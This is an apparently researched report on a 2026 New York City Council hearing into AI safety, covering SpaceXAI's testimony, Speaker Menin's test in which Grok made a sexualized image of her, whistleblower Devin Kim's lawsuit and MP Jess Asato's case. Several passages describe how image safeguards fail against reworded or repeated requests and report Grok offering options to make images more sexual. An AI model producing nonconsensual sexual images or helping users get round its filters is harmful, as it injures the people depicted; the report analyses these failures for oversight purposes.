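Menin demanded that the companies commit, under oath, to holding back any AI model that failed an internal or external safety evaluation. The Spanish news agency EFE reported the demand, but none of the four replies, in a story Calibre800 published as *NY considera 'inaceptables' las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* (2026).

All four companies had already promised something similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they and xAI were among 16 companies that pledged not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below limits that each company set for itself. In February 2025 Meta wrote that it would not release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the danger, and would stop developing one it rated "critical". OpenAI's April 2025 policy let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk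 system without comparable safeguards.

Menin wanted more than this. Her version would have let an outside tester block a release, but she didn't say what would count as failing. If a tester got a model to help plan a cyberattack in 3 out of 100 attempts, for example, somebody would need to have decided beforehand whether 3 was too many. If the company made that decision, its promise would not be much stronger than the one it made in Seoul.

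A sworn "yes" would also have been hard to enforce. Perjury law covers false statements, so if a company broke its promise two years later, its witness would have committed perjury only by knowing at the time of the testimony that the company did not intend to keep it. Three of the four witnesses worked in policy and probably had no authority over what their companies release. The Council would mainly have gained a public commitment it could quote back to the company later.

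### "I don't know"

Menin also asked the executives to quantify the risks. Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation, said he did not have the precise framework for that in front of him. Menin called it "troubling at best" that a company could not quantify such serious risks, according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Clark (2026) headlined a New York politics newsletter *'I don't know'* to describe the companies' answer to Menin about the chances that their products "will kill us all".

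Nobody has measured that probability, so "I don't know" may be the most accurate answer anyone can give. The figures that critics offer are personal judgements, such as the 70% chance of a global catastrophe that Hell Gate attributed to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees who testified. Another, Jacob Coxon, told members it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. Cahill's answer was arguably worse than "I don't know", because it implied that a number existed. Meta's published framework sorts models by the harm they could help someone do, and gives no overall probability.

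Other answers drew complaints because they changed the subject. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said the company took its responsibility "very seriously" and spoke of AI helping scientists to develop cancer treatments. In the headline of *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, Edwards (2026) accused the executives of using such talk to evade the Council's safety questions. The benefits matter when deciding whether to delay a model, since a delay also postpones whatever good it might do. Hell Gate noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just made a similar argument to Politico, saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" because of what they gain from AI. But talk of possible cancer treatments does not explain to council members what OpenAI would do with a model that failed a test.

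Jumaane Williams, the city's Public Advocate (an elected watchdog over city government), asked the four companies which guardrail they would fight hardest, and why. His reasoning, according to a press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026), was that lawmakers should aim for whatever the companies least want. The question is a clever way to get a revealing answer, but the reasoning is a poor rule for writing laws, because a company might object most to a rule that would cost a great deal and protect nobody. The release does not include the companies' answers.

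Reporters were also unimpressed. McDonough (2026) said so in the title, *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*, and 葉 (2026) wrote in a Taiwanese news report, *馬斯克 SpaceXAI 遭紐約傳喚作證 市議會聚焦 AI 倫理與潛在風險*, that the companies had offered no clear solutions to AI's potential risks. The companies' testimony therefore set a low standard for SpaceXAI's witness.

Her questions were also easier in that someone at SpaceXAI knew how Grok's image filters worked, how many people worked on safety and why Devin Kim no longer worked there, whereas no one at Meta could have looked up the chance of human extinction.

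### Castillo Madrid's answers

Gabriela Castillo Madrid testified by video link. Written accounts of her testimony rely heavily on the Council's version. The Riverdale Press took the main exchange from a press release that the Council issued the same day, and EFE's story is mostly about Menin's reaction. Critics' summaries can make a company's answers look less complete than they were, which is a reason to be careful about claims that she failed to say something.

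In the main exchange, Menin said she had used Grok to create a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked Castillo Madrid how that was possible given Grok's "strict controls". Menin was probably repeating the company's own description of its safeguards. Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance" but, according to BKReader, did not directly address the images.

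The Council asked about a specific whistleblower case, that of Kim, who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she was unaware of his termination and of the allegations. According to EFE, Menin said that Castillo Madrid had avoided taking a position on the dismissal. Someone who avoids a subject usually knows something about it, so Menin evidently doubted that Castillo Madrid knew as little as she said.

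Kim also told the Council that only three of about 200 technical employees had worked on safety training in his time there. Neither BKReader nor EFE reports any reply from Castillo Madrid on staffing. "Safety training" covers work on the model itself, so Kim's figure might leave out people who build filters or review reported images, and the company may have hired more people since he left. If the facts supported the company, it could have answered fairly easily with a current headcount by type of work, which would have allowed the Council to judge.

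Her answers on privacy and rogue AI (systems that act outside human control) are harder to reconstruct. Committee chair Carmen De La Rosa complained that "basic questions" on both subjects went unanswered, but did not say which ones.

### The case for the company

SpaceXAI had a reasonable excuse for not explaining Menin's image on the spot. To find out why Grok produced the picture, an engineer would need the exact request, any photograph submitted with it, the time, and the model and account Menin used. Because Grok's output is partly random, the same request might produce a different result on a second try. A government affairs manager who guessed at the cause under oath could easily have said something false. Offering to have the safety team investigate was a cautious and probably sensible reply to a question about one image.

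It was a weaker reply to the more general question of how such images get past the company's controls, which was ten months old by October 2026. Castillo Madrid would not have needed to know anything about Menin's picture to repeat what the company had already told Canada's privacy commissioner about its filters and how users got around them.

She could also have pointed to real changes, such as the January restrictions, the August policy and the drop in undressing edits that researchers had described to Wired. One image that gets through does not prove that the filters stop nothing. To judge how well they work, the Council would have needed to know how many similar requests Grok refused.

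On the larger dangers that the Council had set out to investigate, the company had more in writing than its witness is reported to have used. In August 2025 xAI published its Risk Management Framework, a document on preventing catastrophes, which set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" requests, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.
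- It had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to state something that its other answers show it treats as false.

xAI also wrote that it would temporarily shut a system down if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the risk of a catastrophe. The framework gave SpaceXAI a decent answer to De La Rosa's concerns about rogue AI, and a partial answer to the demand Menin had made of its competitors. A number is easier to check than a statement that a company takes safety seriously.

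A model that gave dishonest answers in 49 cases out of 100 would have met the second condition. xAI also ran or chose the tests, so no outsider could stop a release. Neither condition covered sexualized images, so a version of Grok could have met both and still produced the picture that Menin described.

The company could therefore truthfully say that it worked on safety, even as Menin pointed to her picture and said that it did not, because they were talking about different dangers. The framework mainly covered mass casualties and loss of control, while Menin was asking about a harm done to one person at a time that had already happened to many people. To defend the company well, a witness would have had to explain what it did about both.

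The framework also said that employees had legal protection when they reported imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. This narrow assurance does not obviously help an engineer who tells a manager that the company spends too little on safety, and the Council could not have learned from it whether Kim lost his job for doing that. Castillo Madrid could have declined to discuss a dispute with a former employee, as companies often do, but she said instead that she did not know about it.

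SpaceX did little to make its case outside the hearing. It did not respond when CNBC asked for comment on its agreement to testify, according to Bot Mutiny. Its spokesperson's November assurance about explicit images, given after Oregon sued, was firmer than anything Castillo Madrid is reported to have told the Council. But it described the company's intentions and gave no figures on how often Grok complied.

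### Why Menin called the testimony "not credible"

Menin's verdict in the press release, "simply unacceptable", was milder than her remarks at the hearing, which EFE reported in Spanish. EFE quoted her directly as saying that the testimony "no es creíble" ("is not credible"). Another version of the agency's story, ABC Color's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de "poco creíbles" las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026), used a weaker phrase in its headline, roughly "hardly credible".

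Menin rejected the testimony mainly because the company's message did not match her own experience with Grok. Castillo Madrid presented the company as focused on safety. Menin said that Grok had made sexualized images with her face in seconds and had offered options to make them more sexual. If Grok suggested those options itself, the problem is more serious than a filter that missed a cleverly worded request, because the product would have been encouraging the user to go further. Questions remain about what Menin asked for and how much one test can prove, but the images were a fair reason to doubt a general assurance of safety.

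She also relied on Kim, who testified that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. This testimony would be damaging if the company had applied that standard to real people who had not consented. But the company's rules did not ban all nude pictures of invented adults. If Kim meant only those pictures, the company could have allowed them and still tried hard to protect real people.

Menin found it "extremely worrying" that Castillo Madrid would not discuss Kim's dismissal. If Castillo Madrid was evading the question, as Menin believed, that was a reason to distrust her testimony. If she really had not heard of Kim, her answer was alarming because the company had sent her to testify about its safety practices without telling her about a former employee who said it had fired him over them. How alarming depends partly on how well known his complaint was inside the company at the time.

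EFE also described Menin as upset by the thousands of sexualized images of women and minors that people had made without consent and spread online. The images were good evidence that Grok had caused serious harm, but weaker evidence about the testimony, because many of the known ones dated from before the January restrictions and the company could have improved its safeguards since then. Menin's own test was more relevant to the testimony because it was recent.

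De La Rosa criticized AI companies more broadly, saying the Council had given them an opportunity to build trust with New Yorkers and that it had become clear they could not regulate themselves. After the first hearing, she had some reason to criticize the whole industry, because the companies that sent witnesses voluntarily, or at least without a second hearing, had also left members dissatisfied. But that makes her complaint harder to use against SpaceXAI in particular.

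### False, incomplete or uninformed

A witness at a hearing may lie, give a true answer that leaves out what the questioner needs, or not know the answer. A lie may call for a prosecutor. If the witness is holding something back, members can ask a narrower question, and if she does not know, they need to hear from someone else at the company.

None of Castillo Madrid's reported answers is clearly false. Her statement that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal would be the easiest to disprove, for example with an email about it that she received before the hearing. Menin's reported grounds include no such evidence. "Focused on safety" and "strict controls" are too vague to be plainly true or false, and a company can believe both while running filters that often fail. An answer such as "Grok refuses all sexualized edits of real people" would have been much easier to test, but there is no report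 that she gave one.

Her reply about Menin's image was incomplete. Menin asked how Grok could have produced it, and Castillo Madrid told her who could look into it. The US Supreme Court considered a similar answer in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully answered that his company had had one for about six months, but he had once had a personal account as well. The Court threw out his perjury conviction, holding that the questioner should have noticed the answer did not fit the question and asked again.

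Menin or another member could also have asked again, with questions that required a specific answer or an admission of ignorance, such as "Has your safety team tested Grok with photographs of real people since August?" and "What share of those requests did it refuse?" If Castillo Madrid had answered that the company ran no such tests, that would have been far more useful to members than her offer to investigate.

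The evidence that she lacked knowledge is stronger. She said she did not know about Kim, and she referred Menin to colleagues on the images. De La Rosa used the word "unable", which describes a witness who lacks answers better than one who hides them. A lack of knowledge also fits her job, since a government affairs manager deals with officials and would not normally run image filters or decide whom to fire.

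Castillo Madrid's lack of knowledge does not excuse SpaceXAI, which chose her to testify. The company had at least the eleven days between the hearings to prepare, and the subjects were already public. At the first hearing, the British MP Jess Asato described her legal action over sexualized images that Grok had made of her, and 葉 reported this two days before Castillo Madrid testified. The company's written answers to the Canadian commissioner show that at least some of its staff could discuss image safeguards in detail.

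It is unclear whether SpaceXAI prepared its witness badly or deliberately sent someone who could not say much. Companies have an obvious reason to send such a witness, since an engineer might reveal a weakness that a lawsuit could use. The other companies also mostly sent policy staff, so the choice was not unusual. Written questions to the engineers responsible would help settle the matter. Full answers would indicate that the problem on 16 October was mostly the choice and preparation of the witness, while a refusal would support Menin's suspicion that the company had something to hide.

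### A political verdict

Menin called the testimony not credible, which is not a finding that Castillo Madrid committed perjury. In New York, a person commits perjury by intentionally making a false statement under oath that they do not believe to be true. The most serious form, which carries up to seven years in prison, also requires that the statement matter to the proceeding. Testimony at a Council hearing can qualify because the Council has the legal power to administer oaths, but a district attorney would have to bring the case and prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. New York law also bars prosecutors from proving that a statement was false through one witness's uncorroborated testimony, so Kim's testimony alone would not be enough.

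She also did not find anyone in contempt. SpaceXAI was not under a judge's order, and none of Castillo Madrid's reported answers was an outright refusal to answer.

Menin questioned the witness, supplied the most striking piece of evidence herself and then announced whether she believed the answers. A court would keep these roles apart. At a trial, the company's lawyers could have questioned her about what she typed into Grok, and a judge or jury with no stake in the matter would have decided whom to believe. Legislators do not have to work this way, because they hold hearings to decide what laws to pass and cannot convict anyone. Menin and De La Rosa could pass a bill on AI safety with the votes of 24 colleagues, without proving that Castillo Madrid lied.

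## The images of Speaker Menin as evidence

The Council's evidence against SpaceXAI included one test of Grok, which Menin ran on herself. According to a Council press release quoted by The Riverdale Press, she told Castillo Madrid that she had "created a sexualized image of herself within seconds using Grok". How much this proves depends on how she ran the test, and the published accounts leave out much of that.

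### What Menin reported

The accounts agree that the picture showed Menin and that Grok took only seconds, but they differ on how many pictures there were. The press release refers to one image, while EFE, whose story Calibre800 carried, wrote of "imágenes" (images). BKReader used both, with one image in Menin's demonstration and "the images" in its account of Castillo Madrid's reply. Image generators often return several versions at once, which could explain the difference. If Grok returned four versions for one request, that would be closer to one test than to four, because the request's wording would have passed the check only once.

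It is also unclear when Menin made the picture. BKReader wrote that she "demonstrated" the problem during the hearing, which suggests that the committee watched. In the press release, she tells the witness that she has already done it. A roomful of people would have seen a live test. If she made the picture beforehand, the public has only her word for how she did it, and she was presumably not under oath, since she was asking the questions.

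According to the press release, Menin made the image herself. EFE's wording is less specific and could also mean that an aide made it while she watched.

None of these three accounts establishes whether she uploaded a photograph or, if she did, which one. Her official headshot would have been an obvious choice, since anyone can download it. She could have typed only her name, but Grok would probably need a photograph to draw a city official recognizably. The accounts also omit the wording of her request, the app and account she used, the version of the image model and the number of times she tried.

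Only EFE reported the most damaging detail, that Grok offered options to make the images more sexualized. These may have been fixed menu choices, like the "spicy" mode that came with Grok's video tool in 2025. In that case Grok would probably show the same menu under a picture of anyone, and the company's mistake was to offer it without checking whether the person was real. Grok may instead have written the options for this picture, since chatbots commonly end an answer by suggesting what the user might ask for next. That would be worse, because one part of the system would have been treating the image as sexual after the filters had let it through.

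EFE did not report whether Menin chose any of the options. Grok might have refused to carry them out, in which case the company was advertising options that its own filters block.

### One image and the number of attempts

There is little reason to doubt that Menin obtained the picture. She had a political interest in a striking result, but the company could have searched its own records and exposed her, so inventing one would have been a foolish risk. Castillo Madrid did not dispute the picture in any reported answer.

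At least one request for a sexualized image of a real official apparently passed all of SpaceXAI's checks. That was a failure by the standard of the company's August policy, which forbids users to alter a real person's likeness to put them in a sexual context. The failure is more worrying if Menin used an ordinary headshot and a plainly worded request than if it took an unusual photograph or a cleverly disguised request. One case is enough to disprove a claim that Grok refuses every such request, but it cannot show how often Grok refuses.

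To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose that a safeguard lets through 1% of forbidden requests, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who tries once has a 1% chance of getting a forbidden picture. The chance that Grok refuses 30 times in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one forbidden picture in 30 attempts is therefore 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. The same calculation for other failure rates gives these chances of getting at least one picture:

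| Forbidden requests that get through | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If Menin made only one attempt and got a picture, that would count heavily against the company, because this result is ten times as likely if the safeguard fails on 10% of requests as if it fails on 1%. If she made 30 attempts and got exactly one picture, the result would slightly favor the 1% failure rate, since it has about a 22% chance of happening at that rate and a 14% chance at the 10% rate.

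Even if Grok complied on the first attempt, its failure rate would remain very uncertain. At the usual 95% confidence level, one failure in one attempt is compatible with any rate from 2.5% to 100%. One failure in 30 attempts would narrow the range to between about 0.1% and 17%. Knowing about any refusals would therefore have helped the committee considerably in estimating the rate.

The phrase "within seconds" gives some indication of how many times Menin tried. If she was counting from her first request, she can hardly have tried more than once or twice. But people also use the phrase for the time a program takes to produce the successful image, leaving out any earlier failed attempts.

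Other people's attempts also matter. If 30 Council staff members had each tried once and Menin had described only the attempt that worked, the committee would have heard the same account. She might well not have mentioned a refusal, because it would have been of little use at a hearing.

Real attempts are also not independent, because someone whose request fails usually rewords it. A keyword filter that misses a phrase once will keep missing it, at least until the company changes the filter. Grok could therefore refuse 99% of the wordings people use to request a sexualized picture and still comply nearly every time for a user who has found one of the remaining wordings. Menin's exact wording would be more useful than any percentage to the engineers fixing the problem.

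A 1% failure rate would still be unsafe, because an abuser can keep trying. At that rate, 69 attempts give an about even chance of at least one picture, and at ten seconds each they take less than 12 minutes. Even if Menin had needed 30 attempts, her picture would still have been evidence that Grok protects people poorly against a persistent user. The company can reduce this risk by suspending accounts after several refusals, and the Council could usefully have asked whether it does.

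### Menin's consent

SpaceXAI could object that nobody was wronged, because Menin wanted a picture of herself for the hearing and so had consented to it. The objection is correct about harm, since her picture is not an example of what happened to the women and children whose photographs strangers altered on X.

The objection fails as a point about the safeguards unless Grok could identify the person making the request. The companies had told Canada's privacy commissioner that they had no process for checking consent. Grok would have received a few words and probably a photograph, which a stranger could also have sent. Similarly, a 25-year-old who looks 16 and buys beer without showing identification has broken no law, but her purchase still shows that the shop does not check customers' ages.

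The objection would be somewhat stronger if Menin was signed in to an account in her own name, with her face on the profile. A system could compare the profile photograph with the one being edited and allow more to people who edit pictures of themselves, though there is no evidence that Grok does this. Grok could not have matched her to the profile if she used an aide's account or a new one, which is one reason to find out which account she used.

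The company's own description of its safeguards largely answers the objection. In the November statement that Silverman quoted, a spokesperson condemned explicit images of real people "made without their consent", but the assurance about refusing explicit requests made no exception for people who consent. Under that assurance, Grok should have refused to make an explicit picture of Menin no matter who asked. The assurance did not cover a picture that was only suggestive, whether or not she consented.

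According to the summary from NYC Council (2026), Intro. 504, Nantasha Williams's bill on AI depictions of officials, would let elected officials and candidates notify the owner of an AI system in writing that they do not authorize manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness. The owner would then have to stop users from generating them. If Menin sent such a notice, Grok would have to refuse these requests from everyone, apparently including her, and she could repeat her test without anyone objecting that she had consented to the images.

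### Repeating the test

An outsider who wanted to repeat the test would need several things from Menin:

- the original photograph, if she used one, as the same file
- every request in order and word for word, including any that Grok refused
- everything that Grok returned, including the options, ideally in a screen recording
- the app or website, the type of account, its settings and the image model
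- the date, time and place

Where a request was made matters because X's January rule on bikini and underwear pictures depended on local law, so the same request might work in one state and fail in another.

Menin could still keep the picture private. The Council could give the file to an independent examiner and publish only its hash. Anyone who later received the file could use the hash to confirm that nobody had swapped it.

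It may already be impossible to repeat the request exactly, because the older of the two image models in use on the day of the hearing was due to shut down in early November. The company also says it keeps adjusting its protections. A refusal from Grok today would therefore not show that Menin was wrong about October, though a second sexualized picture would suggest that the fault had lasted.

Anyone who repeats the test should run the request many times. Even 100 refusals in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and they would cover only one face and one wording. Tests with many different photographs and requests are a better guide to what Grok usually does.

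SpaceXAI could learn more from Menin's single case than any outsider could. If it kept the records and knew which account she used, it could probably find out which model handled the request and how the filters scored it. A score just short of the cut-off would suggest lowering the cut-off. If the filters rated the picture as plainly harmless, a new cut-off would not help much, and the company would have to retrain or replace the filters.

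No result of the investigation that Castillo Madrid had offered, and no other company reply about Menin's picture, appears to have become public by early December. In its November statement about the state lawsuits, the company said the misuse of Grok happened "earlier this year", before it tightened its protections, and blamed people who were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

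Menin's picture does not fit that explanation well. She was describing a problem with Grok in October, and a user who gets a sexualized image within seconds has not had to work very aggressively, unless she made earlier attempts that she did not mention. The spokesperson also told Newsweek that the company keeps testing its protections. De La Rosa's committee could ask in its follow-up letters for the results of those tests and for anything the safety team found about Menin's picture.

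## The former engineer's testimony and lawsuit

The committee could learn little from Menin's test about how the company had decided what Grok should refuse, or how many people worked on the problem. Devin Kim, who helped train Grok from 2024 until xAI fired him in September 2025, could describe some of this firsthand.

### Kim's work at xAI

Kim was an early xAI employee who joined its post-training team. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), where Kim is now president, he led the tooling and research infrastructure for this work. He was previously an engineer at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. There he worked on trust and safety systems, the filters and review processes that online services use against abuse.

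His job put him in a good position to know how xAI trained Grok to behave, but he had less reason to know how X moderated pictures after Grok had posted them, or how well the separate filters on image requests worked. Because he built tools for a research team, he also may not have attended the meetings where executives decided what Grok would allow.

CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. It announced Kim's appointment to a newly created role on 2 June 2026, a week before he sued. Its press release described him as joining "from xAI", though he had left nine months earlier, and did not mention that the company had fired him.

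### What he told the committee

Kim's best-known claim is that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees, or 1.5%, worked on AI safety training. BKReader reported the figure, and EFE reported his remark about "tasteful nudes". Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, drew on the local broadcaster PIX11 for several other claims, most of them about weapons and about Kim's boss. The reports give uneven detail about when each thing happened and how Kim knew of it:

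| Kim's claim | Period | How he would know |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training | His time at xAI, with no date for the count | Probably first-hand, since he built systems for training Grok |
| The company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable | Not reported | Not reported |
| He warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons | Before September 2025 | First-hand |
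| His boss called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway | Before September 2025 | First-hand, if the boss said it to him |
| The company pressed him to bypass safety features | Before September 2025 | First-hand |
| The company fired him just before he was to present safety problems to management | September 2025 | First-hand for the timing, but the motive is his inference |

The remark about AI killing everyone is the most shocking of these, but it is hard to use as evidence. Kang's article also appeared in Korean, so the English quotation may be a translation of a translation. Even if the quotation is exact, the boss might have been making a bleak joke. His actions on Kim's requests would be better evidence of the company's attitude than anything he said.

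The claim about bypassing safety features is also ambiguous, because Kang's short account could describe several different requests. Researchers often need a version of a model without its usual refusals, for example to measure how much information it can give about making weapons, so a request to build one for testing would be normal. It would be much more serious if managers had asked Kim to remove protections from the public version of Grok or to skip a safety check before a release.

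### The remark about "tasteful nudes"

This is the only one of Kim's reported claims that directly concerns sexual images, and it is unclear whether he meant images of real people or only of fictional adults.

xAI's rules during most of Kim's last year would have left some room for either reading. Its usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the company could have decided that an artistic nude was not pornographic. It could also have used "tasteful" only for invented adults, to separate mild nudity from explicit sex. Kim was still at xAI when it launched Grok Imagine with its "spicy" mode in the summer of 2025, so the company was making decisions about nudity while he worked there.

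If Kim was describing those decisions, his testimony helps explain how Grok's problem in December 2025 arose. It is much less informative about October 2026, when Castillo Madrid testified, because by then the policy prohibited any undressing of real people.

The company's instructions to its data workers would probably show what the phrase meant. AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers and give them written guidelines with examples of acceptable and unacceptable output. xAI's guidelines from mid-2025 should show whether it had a separate rule for nude pictures of real people. The committee could ask for the guidelines by date, and for any later version that changed the rule.

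### The lawsuit

Kim sued X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court of California for Santa Clara County. The case is *Kim v. X.AI Corp.*, number 26CV495445, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the California employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw. SpaceX bought xAI after Kim left and before he sued.

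The former engineer says he repeatedly warned the company's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) lists the risks as discrimination, misinformation and misuse in developing dangerous weapons. He claims in his complaint that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, with examples ranging from "fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story.

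None of these summaries lists sexualized images among Kim's warnings. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) noted that the suit came months after the uproar over Grok undressing people, but that connects the two only by timing. If Kim had warned managers about nudification in 2025, his lawyers would have had strong reason to put it near the top of the complaint, where reporters would have seen it. He may therefore have been right about the company's general approach to safety without having foreseen this failure.

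Kim blames his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, more than Musk. In his account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Ba flouted Musk's directives, rejected the mechanisms Kim proposed and abruptly fired him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders. This differs from the more familiar account, in which Musk himself wanted no safeguards. It also helps Kim as a plaintiff, because the company can hardly call his requests unreasonable if its own chief executive had asked for the same thing.

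Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge. He seeks compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that their conduct was unlawful. He says losing his job cost him equity in the company.

### What Kim has to prove

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including when they report it to a supervisor. An employee who was mistaken about the violation can still win, so Kim's retaliation claim does not require him to show that Grok was dangerous.

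This explains why the complaint describes AI risks as future "unlawful acts". A warning that a chatbot is careless about biological weapons does not clearly report a violation of the law, and the company can argue that Kim was only disagreeing about priorities. His warnings about discrimination may fit the statute more easily, because laws against discrimination are old and detailed. California has since passed SB 53, which protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it took effect in January 2026, too late to apply to Kim.

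If the warnings do qualify, Kim must show that they probably contributed to his firing. The company would then have to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for a legitimate reason. The timing of the firing, close to the presentation, helps Kim, especially if he had already sent his slides to Ba. It would help him less if the company had begun planning his departure before the presentation was scheduled.

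xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in June. Their formal answer may not reveal much either, because California often lets a defendant reply to a complaint with a general denial of everything in it. The company would have to give its reasons for firing Kim later, when the two sides exchange evidence. If he signed an arbitration agreement, as many technology workers do, the company could also try to move the dispute to a private arbitrator, and the public might never see that evidence.

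In mid-October Kang described the suit without mentioning a ruling or settlement. Employment cases in California commonly take more than a year, so a trial by December would have been unusually quick. Kim's account of the firing remains an allegation, and the company has had few opportunities to rebut it in detail.

The suit makes it more surprising that Castillo Madrid said she had not heard of his case, because it had been public for four months by the time of the hearing and national news agencies had covered it. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath, according to Kang. That is a stronger claim than calling the testimony "not credible", and the lawsuit does not prove it. SpaceX has thousands of employees and is involved in many lawsuits, so someone who deals with governments could miss a particular suit.

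### Kim's interests

Kim stands to gain money if a jury believes that xAI neglected safety and punished him for saying so. He sued three days before SpaceX's record stock market debut, when the company would have been especially keen to avoid bad publicity. California generally allows two years to sue for wrongful discharge, so no deadline forced him to file that week. But any competent lawyer would advise such timing, whether the complaint was true or false, because it helps equally in either case.

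His new job gives him another interest, because his story supports CAIS's argument that AI companies need to take safety more seriously. But CAIS also had ties to Musk's company. Peters and Roth (2023), in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, reported that Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, had become an adviser there. CAIS researchers also helped create MASK, the honesty test that xAI later adopted in its Risk Management Framework. If Hendrycks was still advising the company in 2025, he might know whether Kim raised his concerns at the time.

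There are also reasons to take Kim seriously. He lost a senior position and, by his account, valuable equity, though this counts in his favor only if he lost the job because of his warnings. Exaggerating in public would have been risky, since the company's lawyers can compare everything he told the Council with his complaint and his old emails. His claim about staffing is also specific enough that the company could disprove it if it were false, and a dishonest witness would usually avoid making such a claim.

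Kim's main limitation as a witness is that he left about three months before xAI added its "Edit Image" button, and the restrictions of January 2026 came after that. He could have seen the earlier launch of editing through @grok, but he has no first-hand knowledge of how the company handled the surge in December or what it has done since. Castillo Madrid's colleagues would be better witnesses on those subjects, if the company let them speak.

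### Checking the staffing figure

Kim's total of 200 technical employees was probably a rough average or a count from one moment, since a growing company's headcount would not stay at exactly 200 for more than a year. The total matters less than the number who worked on safety training, which Kim put at three. If xAI had 300 technical employees, those three would be 1% of them instead of 1.5%, and hardly anyone's opinion of the company would change. If nine of the 200 worked on safety training, the share would be 4.5%, which is still small but three times Kim's figure.

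Kim could help by naming the three people, in private if necessary. They could then say whether they worked on safety full time and whether anyone else did the same work under another title. An engineer who spends one day a week teaching Grok to refuse requests for weapons might count as a safety employee in the company's figures but not in Kim's. xAI also employed hundreds of people to write and rate training examples, some of which probably concerned safety, and the term "technical employees" may not include them.

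Several company records would give a more reliable count:

- organization charts for two or three dates between 2024 and September 2025
- payroll or personnel records with job titles
- records of who wrote the code and data for safety training
- the share of computing time that the company gave to that training

The last item would be particularly useful, since three people with plenty of computing power might achieve more than ten without it. The slides for Kim's cancelled presentation could also help, because if they contain the same figure, he was using it before he had a lawsuit or a job at CAIS.

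Ba would be an important witness on the staffing and the firing. He led research and safety efforts at xAI and announced in February 2026 that he was leaving (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). At least six other researchers and another co-founder had left within a few weeks. Former employees may find it easier to speak than current ones, though many will have signed confidentiality agreements.

Other reporting broadly supports Kim. In February 2026 The Washington Post reported that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, very close to Kim's number. However, the Post's sources were unnamed and could have included Kim. CNN had reported in January that several safety staff, including the head of product safety, left shortly before the surge in undressing. That title suggests that some of xAI's safety staff worked outside model training, and Kim may not have counted them. According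 to MadRobot, New Mexico's lawsuit also alleges that the company ignored warnings from staff, but this would independently support Kim only if the warnings came from someone else.

In February, Musk wrote on X that safety was everyone's job at the company, and dismissed separate safety departments as a way to reassure outsiders. His statement does not contradict Kim's count, and shared responsibility is a reasonable principle for simple precautions. It works less well for specialized tasks, such as testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon, because an engineer with other deadlines is unlikely to take them on unless a manager assigns them.

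Kim's lawsuit may never settle how many of his colleagues worked on safety. A jury could find that xAI fired him for his warnings without deciding that number, or it could reject his claim because the company had another reason to fire him, even if his figure was correct. The Council can ask for the organization charts without waiting for the court.

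## Testimony and lawsuits by people Grok depicted

Kim left xAI before the surge in sexualized images, so he could tell the Council little about how they affected people. Jess Asato, a British MP, could tell it more because some of the images depicted her.

### Jess Asato's testimony and her claim in London

Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, testified at the first hearing, on 5 October. BKReader's story on the follow-up hearing left unclear which day she testified, but EFE and 葉 both placed her at the first.

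Asato says that in January 2026 X users had Grok make pictures of her in a bikini and an explicit video. According to her court filing, the video shows someone chloroforming her and preparing to sexually assault her. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* that other users shared the images on X and generated more from them. Neither BKReader nor 葉 reported how Asato found out, but the images circulated openly on X, so she or someone she knew could easily have come across them.

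Asato reportedly told the Council that AI must be safe for the whole world, and she is not reported to have backed a particular bill. Her case still filled a gap in Menin's evidence, because strangers made the images of Asato without asking her, whereas Menin had deliberately made a picture of herself. But Asato's images dated from January, so they are weaker evidence about Grok's safeguards in October.

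Asato sued xAI in the High Court in England on 3 June for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She argues that the company is liable even though users wrote the requests. She wants damages, a formal acknowledgement that what happened to her was unlawful, and an order that xAI comply with UK law.

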